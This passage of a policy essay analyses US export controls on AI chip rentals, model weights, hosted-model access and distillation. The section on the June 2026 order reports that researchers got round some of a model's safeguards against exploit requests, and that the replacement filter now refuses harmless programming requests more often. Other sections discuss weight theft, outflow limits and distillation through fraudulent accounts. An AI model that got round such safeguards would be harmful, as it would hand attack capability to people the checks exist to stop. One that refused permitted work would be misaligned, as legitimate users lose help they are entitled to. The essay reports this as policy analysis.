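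BIS's position has some logic, since someone who builds a data centre for a single Chinese customer is in a sense importing chips for that customer, whereas the 2009 opinion was about computing services in general. But it is hard to see why BIS was still considering how to respond to rentals in October 2023 if it had just restricted the largest of them. A court may not settle the matter soon, because the 2018 Act exempts BIS from much of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

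### The case for leaving rental open

Renting chips to Chinese developers through the cloud could let the United States see what they are doing. Tan notes that American surveillance law allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. However, most of the known rentals are outside the United States, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer those locations because the US government can see less there. This is therefore a better argument for letting them rent chips in the United States than for letting them rent elsewhere.

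Rental also earns money for American chip companies and for the countries that host the data centres. Many Chinese customers have signed five- to seven-year contracts. Nvidia could probably sell most of the chips elsewhere, but half-built data centres can't move. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that an unnamed company in Singapore told the Financial Times it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The host countries may resent a rule that costs them business and gives Washington more authority over companies on their territory, and some may turn to Chinese chips once enough are available for export.

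A subtler argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that the United States could cut off their access later, in a crisis. Rented computing power is an unusually pure example of the dependence Hirschman described, because a renter has no stock of chips to fall back on. But Tan warns that Washington can cut off access only once. If it does so before a crisis, Chinese companies will have time to find alternatives.

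The ability to cut off cloud access gives the United States more leverage over companies running models than over companies training them. If a Chinese company runs its chatbot on servers in Malaysia, a cut-off could stop much of the service within days. If it has already trained a model there, it keeps the weights, and a cut-off prevents only the next training run. To use this leverage, the United States would have to be willing to break contracts between foreign companies at short notice. The November rule preserves some of the leverage, since BIS can still approve some rentals and withdraw its approval later.

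Critics also expect the rule to speed up China's move to its own chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027 and may now shift up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which cites Reuters. But Chinese factories cannot expand quickly enough to meet the demand, and analysts expect Tencent's total spending to fall. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said, "It sets everyone back in China."

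### The case for closing it

If a developer is barred from buying a chip because of how it might use the chip, it should also be barred from renting one for that use. Tan accepts this argument for training advanced models and analysing intelligence, which a customer can do over a network. Possession still matters for some military uses, such as autonomous weapons that cannot rely on a connection to a data centre in Malaysia. Rental is therefore a bigger problem for a policy meant to slow Chinese AI than for one meant to keep chips out of weapons.

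Defenders of rental have argued that individual customers are too small to matter, which is a fair point about INF Tech but not about Tencent. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, which Tan considers enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train one. Tencent had reportedly arranged to lease 100,000 chips from the American company Oracle, which cancelled the deal in early November 2026 after US officials objected.

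ChinaTalk estimates how much closing the route would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power in large clusters. For every tenth of the rented computing power that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 would be slightly more than a month, so a six-month delay would require stopping more than half. The share the rule would stop is very uncertain because it depends on how many licences BIS grants, how it polices the exception for recommendations, and how many Chinese customers hide behind intermediaries, as some may have done at Megaspeed.

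A six-month delay in getting computing power would probably set Chinese models back by less than six months. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Chinese developers can narrow the gap in other ways, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). They would still need chips to offer the resulting models to millions of customers, and the limit of 758 H100s also applies to that use.

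Enforcement may be easier than the number of possible loopholes suggests, because rental on this scale needs large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Three data centres in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese customers. Their operators also need new chips from Nvidia every few years, so the threat to cut off future supplies is serious. Small clusters scattered among many cloud companies would be much harder to find, but also much less useful for training large models.

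## Model weights as files that can be copied or published

A Chinese developer that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia takes home only a file of model weights, which is much harder to control than the chips that produced it. A thousand H100s in their servers weigh about 16 tonnes, come from very few factories and can be in only one country at a time. Anyone who has the weights can make a perfect copy for almost nothing, without a factory. If someone steals a copy, the owner still has the original and so may not notice.

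Officials can seize smuggled servers, but neither the developer nor any government can get published weights back once other people have copied them onto their own computers.

### The size of the file

Some of the larger open-weight models have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill a file of 1,000 gigabytes. Network speeds are in bits, eight to the byte, so a connection of one gigabit a second would need

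8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds,

or about two and a quarter hours. Developers often train with two bytes per weight and then round the numbers to one byte or half a byte, which makes the file smaller at some cost in quality.

| Bytes per weight | File size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
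| 1 | 1,000 GB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 11 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |

A thief with a poor connection could carry the file out on a drive that fits in a pocket.

A thief who copied the weights would still need chips to run the model. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold the version that stores each weight in one byte. A weapons laboratory could therefore run a stolen model on a single smuggled server, but a company offering it to millions of people would need thousands of servers.

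### The precedent of encryption software

The United States has previously tried to control exports of encryption software, which people could copy as easily as model weights. This software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For decades the government kept encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department.

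The fullest study of export controls on encryption is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had security clearances. The committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose the ability to read foreign messages over time, but wanted to slow the loss.

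From 1992 companies could export mass-market software fairly easily if it used certain ciphers with 40-bit keys. There are 2⁴⁰ possible keys of that length, about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second can try them all in 13 days, and a hundred such computers can in about three hours. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used borrowed workstations to break a 40-bit key from the Netscape web browser in eight days. Many American companies sold one version of their software everywhere, so the limit also left customers in the United States with weak encryption.

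By then strong encryption had already spread abroad. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991, and other people soon put it on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

In 1994 officials decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported anywhere, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. PGP's supporters took advantage of this in 1997 by carrying a new version to Europe as printed books, which more than 70 volunteers scanned and turned back into software.

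Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government over a similar distinction. Bernstein had described an encryption method called Snuffle in a scientific paper, a computer program and plain English instructions. The State Department at first said that all three needed a licence, then dropped the requirement for the paper after Bernstein sued. Two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). They reasoned that programmers write source code for people to read as well as for computers, so requiring a licence to publish it restrains speech in advance. Officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, and no court could review the refusal.

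That ruling is weaker evidence that code is free speech than people often claim. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records that the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999. The court had agreed to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed the rules before those judges decided it.

The National Research Council had recommended loosening the controls more gradually. It wanted the government to lift them for products with 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values as 40-bit keys, and to raise the limit periodically. It thought export controls could slow the spread of products but not of knowledge. Its proposed limit was soon outdated, because in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government stopped limiting key length for most buyers. Companies could export retail products with encryption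 of any strength after a single review, and programmers could publish source code if they told the government where to find it.

The National Research Council judged that the encryption controls had contained American hardware fairly well and had slowed the spread of encryption generally. But they worked by delaying that spread, and they stopped working once the free alternatives were good.

### How weights differ from encryption

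The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that a model's design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but that the model produces nonsense without trained weights. To train new weights for a frontier model, a rival would need thousands of advanced chips for months. If chip controls keep those chips away, the rival has to steal the weights or wait for somebody to publish them. Controls on weights and on chips therefore support each other. Encryption had no equivalent, because a good programmer could write the software from a published description.

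Weights also go out of date. A leading model from 2024 is now well behind models that anyone can download, so a government that keeps a new model from a rival for a year may have achieved most of what it wanted. By contrast, a strong cipher from 1991 can still protect a message today, so delaying its spread by a year only postponed a permanent loss for the intelligence agencies.

Model weights are in one respect harder to control than encryption software. Much of the benefit of the encryption rules came from ordinary foreign offices using whatever encryption their software included, so it mattered less that a determined spy could get PGP. The main concern with weights is a determined spy, who needs only one copy.

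The free-speech argument is probably weaker for weights too, because people don't learn ideas by reading a trillion numbers the way programmers do by reading source code. But researchers study weights and publish them as part of their scientific work, so a court might still object to a licence that officials could refuse at will.

### Classification 4E091

In January 2025, BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List for the first time as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

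BIS counted operations with the usual rule of thumb and explained where its factor of six comes from. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a unit of text, and in about four more operations when the computer works out how to adjust it. At 400 trillion operations a second, 10,000 H100s would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days, to reach the threshold.

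BIS chose this level because smaller models were already on computers worldwide, and foreign developers offered similar ones. A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, and officials would presume denial for most countries. However, companies from the United States and 18 close partners could receive the weights without a licence, even at their sites in most other countries, if they met strict security conditions. The rule put no new limits on using a model over a network.

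Published weights were exempt. An American developer therefore needed permission to send its model to a bank in Brazil, but not to post it online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. BIS defended the exemption by saying that it knew of no published model above 10²⁶ operations, and that the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks "for now". That was a reasonable judgement about the models of early 2025, but the exemption had no upper limit, so it would also cover more powerful models published later.

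The threshold also rose with the best published model. BIS would estimate how many operations a developer using published methods would need to match that model, and any model trained with fewer operations was not controlled. The estimate would not fall when training methods improved. This neatly addressed the problem that had made the computer limits of the 1990s unworkable, because the control would loosen automatically as comparable technology became available abroad. A Chinese developer could therefore remove American models from the control list by publishing a better one.

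A company could train published weights further and keep the result secret. The new weights stayed free of export controls unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the current estimate of the operations used to train the best published model, whichever was higher.

The rule reached unusually far. Through a new foreign direct product rule, BIS claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained abroad using controlled American chips or foreign-made chips subject to American rules.

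Suppose that matching the best published model would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, a quarter of which is 4 × 10²⁵. Four hypothetical models show how the rule would have worked.

| Model | Training operations | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's secret model, for sale to a Brazilian bank | 3 × 10²⁶ | Yes | It exceeds both 10²⁶ and the estimate for the best published model |
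| Another American company's secret model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | No | It exceeds 10²⁶ but not the estimate |
| An Indian company's secret version of the best published model | 1.6 × 10²⁶ by the original developer and 3 × 10²⁵ more in India | No | The extra training is less than 4 × 10²⁵ |
| An Emirati company's secret model, trained in Abu Dhabi on H100s | 2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | The chips bring the weights under American law |

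The second model would have been covered until somebody published a stronger one. The Emirati company would have needed an American licence to send its own model to a branch in Saudi Arabia, but could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights.

BIS also accounted for distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data generated by a single secret model, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model. A model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore cross the threshold if the model that generated its data had used 8 × 10²⁵. The developer would often not know the second figure, and BIS did not explain how to find it.

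BIS never enforced the control on model weights, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked. The text stayed in the regulations, and the National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that officials could revive the control without writing a new regulation. In November, officials deleted it and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight.

The conditions for selling H200-class chips to China still include one restriction on weights. The National Law Review reports that cloud companies receiving the chips must promise not to transfer weights trained on them. A company could easily break this promise without anyone noticing, but one that wants more chips has a reason to keep it.

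### Keeping weights from thieves

A licence requirement does not prevent theft, so the 2025 rule also set security conditions for controlled weights that companies stored abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online copy of the text, lists them. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data, in rooms without windows, with constant patrols or an alarm system that brought guards within 15 minutes. Companies also had to vet staff and watch for insiders who might help a foreign government.

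They also had to limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answers users' questions. For a file of 1,000 gigabytes, that speed is

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes a second.

That rate is very slow for a network but carries quite a lot of text. A user who receives 50 pieces of text a second, at four bytes each, uses 200 bytes a second, so legitimate answers to about 320 users would reach the limit. A popular service could not detect theft from speed alone and would also have to check that the outgoing data was really answers.

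In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the data centre. They thought protecting weights from the most capable governments would take years of further investment. The strictest security measures would slow down America's private AI companies, whose staff need to work with the weights every day.

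Weights shared with trusted outsiders have leaked at least twice. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither model was at the frontier, so the recipients probably had less reason to be careful than a company storing the world's best model.

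The number of places that hold a copy matters as much as the security of each. Suppose that each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. A developer with one site would probably keep them secret for decades. With 20 sites, the chance of a loss in the first year is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

This conflicts with trade, because developers put copies near their foreign customers to give them faster answers. BIS recognised that American companies might need to store models abroad, and chose to regulate that storage rather than forbid it.

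### Chinese open-weight models

Good security protects model weights from theft, but it doesn't limit access when developers publish them, as the leading Chinese developers often have. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that allows almost any use, and US government evaluators called it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time. The following month, Moonshot AI promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which had just topped a major ranking of coding models.

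The National Law Review collected figures on how widely people use such models:

- Chinese models processed roughly 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, in mid-2026.
- Users had downloaded the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba more than a billion times.
- About 40 per cent of new models that developers adapted from existing ones and posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, were based on Qwen.

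These numbers exaggerate China's share of overall AI use. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who compare prices, and its total leaves out the huge number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly. A single company's computers may also download the same file hundreds of times. The figure for adapted models is more informative because it shows which models developers choose to build on.

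Governments have also chosen Chinese open-weight models. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model, SEA-LION, to a Qwen base. Both countries buy American chips and belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. More than a third of the national AI projects that start from an open model use an American one.

Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their model weights, because a company that lacks the chips to serve the whole world can still win foreign users if they run its model on their own hardware. These published models limit what an American control on weights could achieve. They are some months behind the best American models, so keeping American weights secret protects roughly those months of advantage. That lead is still valuable if a new model can find flaws in military software that its predecessors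 could not, but it matters little for the ordinary business uses that make up most of the market.

### Rules on Chinese AI technology

China also controls exports of AI technology. In August 2020 its commerce and science ministries added personalised recommendation systems and several speech technologies to the list of technologies that need an export licence. President Trump was then trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, and the change gave Beijing a veto over the sale of the app's recommendation algorithm. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the American company Meta had complied with such rules when it bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders.

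These rules have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing their weights. Beijing has been stricter about the sale of an algorithm to an American buyer than about the free release of models to anyone. BIS took a similar approach with 4E091. Beijing could still restrict publication, but a new restriction would apply only to future models.

Politicians in the United States have mostly worried about Chinese models coming in. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all imports of AI technology from China. Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from its systems.

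The risk of using a Chinese model depends on where it runs. An engineer who types controlled technical data into a chatbot on a Chinese server may be exporting that data to China. If the engineer instead downloads the weights and runs them on an American server, no data goes to China, although the model could still have hidden flaws or political biases. A government could therefore protect data by banning Chinese chatbots while still allowing Chinese weights.

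A general ban on the weights would also be hard to enforce. Government departments and large cloud companies would obey it because they have lawyers and inspectors, but officials could hardly check every programmer's laptop. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instead encouraged American developers to publish more of their own models. Publishing them may be the only way to compete for users in places like Singapore, where an American import ban would not apply.

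## Access to hosted models and the order of June 2026

The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models secret and offer the models in hosted form. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. The customer never receives a chip to resell or a file of weights to copy. If the provider closes the account, the customer loses access at once, anywhere in the world.

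A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a chip or a published file, but it is hard to withdraw from only some users. An exporter shipping a server has a delivery address and can check who owns the buyer. A popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and the provider may know little about each one except an email address, a payment card and a rough location. Using location to infer nationality would misclassify a French student in Boston and an American on holiday in Paris.

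Export law asks for a finer distinction still. A "foreign person" is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so two French colleagues in the same office may fall on different sides. Suppose a provider had a check that was right 99.9 per cent of the time. With 100 million foreign users, it would still let in

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 people,

each of them a possible violation. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a requirement on Anthropic, which had no check of this kind.

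### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards meant to block dangerous requests involving such flaws. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government.

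Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's is-informed letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before Anthropic provided either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Because it could not check nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

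On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mondaq notes that this letter did not address Fable 5, so formally Anthropic's foreign engineers could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

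Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries could use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's, which was that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws.

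After the dispute ended, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do the same. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though harmless programming requests are now refused more often.

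The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but they are the most specific evidence either side has published. One of the models that matched Fable 5 was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, so if the tests are right, the order withheld an ability that China already had. Officials may have worried less about this bypass than about later ones, since only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using Mythos 5's abilities. That would be a serious reason for caution, but it would not explain why the order had to take effect within 90 minutes.

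Relations between the government and Anthropic were already bad. Earlier in the year the government had blacklisted the company for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes some observers who saw the order as further punishment and another who thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its model was.

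### Whether using a model is an export

The order was lawful only if the models were items the Commerce Department can control and letting a foreigner use them counted as an export. Both claims were new. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the department might have been controlling: the weights, the models' answers, or any use of the running models.

The weights are the easiest case. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weights file probably receives controlled technology, which would be a deemed export. But ordinary users never receive that file, so a control on the weights would have applied to only some of the company's staff, possibly including the people needed to fix the bypass.

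Some answers might also qualify as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool could fit that definition, but a draft contract for a lawyer would not. This theory could justify blocking certain answers, but Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that they would help to make.

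The remaining question is whether using the model is itself a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares use of the model with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

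The department's best reply is probably that a user can extract a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, as Chinese developers have done on a large scale. But extraction takes a great many exchanges, so the risk is a reason to restrict customers who seem to be collecting answers, but only a weak reason to treat one question from a Canadian programmer as an export.

The order also conflicted with BIS's long-standing advice on cloud services, and with the assumption behind the Remote Access Security Act that BIS needed new powers to control remote use.

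Lutnick cited two authorities for the order, and neither fits it well. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied it much more broadly, including to British banks and Canadian programmers.

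Lutnick's first letter made no exception for anybody, whereas the chip rules still let trusted buyers in Britain have chips. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account from Britain, but the chip rules allow for trusted buyers even though smugglers send chips through Malaysia.

On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that is-informed letters don't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). His answer describes the usual practice for such letters, but it doesn't settle whether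 this particular authority required more.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, a Californian maker of software for lawyers, sued on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. It claimed that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Legion argued that no statute authorised the order, and that courts should expect clear authorisation from Congress for an agency decision of such economic importance. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, points out that the Supreme Court had used the second argument in February when it struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs.

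No judge ruled on the government's legal theory. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The government can therefore use the same theory again, and a company that regains access within weeks will have little reason to keep suing.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models, and that Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the controls. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. The threat of another letter may therefore restrict more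 models than the first letter did, without giving a court anything to review.

### The reaction abroad

The leaders of the G7 met in France from 15 to 17 June, while the models were still off. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), although he welcomed American recognition that such models could be dangerous. He warned that nobody would want to buy American AI if the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next". He also promised more money for French AI companies.

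Companies had made the same complaint about "light switch diplomacy" in the 1980s, but Soviet buyers could at least keep using machines they had already received. Fable 5 was a hosted model, so its users had no copy to keep using.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson and spoke of a need to "build out and diversify", according to WTOP's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* describes this scheme as a possible way round the restrictions. The scheme would have made the control more selective, as the 26 June exemption for a few organisations did.

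Building a national alternative is difficult. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that advanced models are becoming part of a country's defence against cyberattacks, that the United States has shown it can withdraw them, and that almost no other country can replace them. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a budget that pays for one leading model today would pay for about a twelfth of one in two years.

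Better methods, however, halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability roughly every eight months. A determined country can therefore build a model as capable as older ones, which would handle much routine defensive work. Woodward and Rogoyski think most governments should instead run open-weight or licensed models on hardware they control, at a cost of tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Many national projects offer less independence than they appear to. About 70 per cent of those tracked by the Center for a New American Security involve a foreign partner, usually an American one.

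### Whether customers will move to open-weight models

Critics of the order expect it to push customers towards models that no government can switch off, and the best of those are Chinese. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, says European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Rasser is more cautious, arguing that each unpredictable interruption risks sending them to a rival.

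The order gives customers a reason to switch to Chinese open-weight models, but there is little evidence that many have switched because of it. These models had been gaining users for more than a year before the order, partly because they cost less, so their popularity in mid-2026 can't show how much the order contributed. Measuring its effect would require comparing similar customers before and after 12 June, some who had lost Fable 5 and some who had never used it.

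A simple calculation suggests that most customers would add an open-weight model as a backup and keep the American one. Suppose a company gains 100 a day from the best hosted model and 80 a day from an open-weight model on its own servers. Over a year, the hosted model is still the better choice unless it is off for more than a fifth of the time, or 73 days. An interruption of 18 days would cost the company 1,800 if it had nothing else, but only

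18 × (100 − 80) = 360

if it had the open-weight model ready. The numbers are invented and leave out the cost of maintaining two systems. They also don't suit a hospital or an army, for which one badly timed interruption could matter more than a year of slightly better answers.

Satellite navigation followed this pattern. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Most phones now use GPS together with rival systems. American AI companies could likewise keep their foreign customers while Washington lost much of its power to threaten those customers, as Clayton and colleagues' model of coercion would predict.

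The backup is noticeably worse for cybersecurity. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to get through. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. It completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest American models. The evaluators had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance. Even so, a country that relied on Kimi K3 would have had a weaker tool than the one it lost in June.

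Access to open-weight models can also be restricted for political reasons. By July 2026, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep the hardware to run such models and their own copies of the weights, which would remain available if a download site disappeared.

### Distillation

A competitor can learn from a model's answers even if the provider guards the weights perfectly. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't copy the weights, and each exchange looks like ordinary customer use.

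NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

Companies have worked on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic revealed that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Just Security. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. The accounts broke Anthropic's rules, but most of them could have looked ordinary when viewed individually.

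If each answer contained 1,000 pieces of text, the total would be 16 billion pieces, or about 64 gigabytes. A file of a trillion weights is more than ten times as large, so limits on outgoing data that would stop a thief from taking the weights might not stop distillation. Sixteen billion is less than 0.2 per cent of the 10 trillion pieces of text that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch. Distillation therefore can't replace ordinary training, but it can provide good examples of particular skills, such as programming, for a model that already has general knowledge.

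On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models "at an industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as describing distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

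Chinese officials had already responded in July, when American officials raised the subject at talks in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. China's commerce ministry also said that month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Chinese officials are right about the technique, which is legal and common elsewhere, but their reply doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

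Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

The second view seems more likely. Kimi K3 topped the coding ranking in July, ahead of Fable 5. Fable 5 had been available for a total of only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3, so its answers could have contributed only late in the work, if at all. Moonshot could have learned from older American models, but a developer that only imitated those would struggle to surpass a newer one. However, one ranking is limited evidence, and Kimi K3 was well behind on the cybersecurity tests. The Shanghai researchers also warned that heavy reliance on distillation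 could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation weakens chip controls because one answer that took a lot of computing power to produce in an American data centre can save a Chinese developer a good deal of trial and error, although the developer still needs chips.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, expects the benefit to shrink as American companies get better at detecting the practice. Providers can look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, which is easier if they keep records. Anthropic had begun to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to catch misuse, and acknowledged that this did some harm to its relations with customers. Stricter identity checks would make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but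 they would also burden the honest foreign customers whom the June order had already alarmed. Even after a provider closes an account, the developer that used it can keep training later models on the answers it collected.

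## Denial, dependence and China's own chip industry

Chinese developers can smuggle American chips, rent them abroad or train their own models on the answers of American models, but they still rely on American technology when they do. Using chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies would avoid that reliance. How long the controls can last therefore depends partly on how quickly those companies improve, and critics think the controls are speeding them up.

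### The arguments for selling and for withholding

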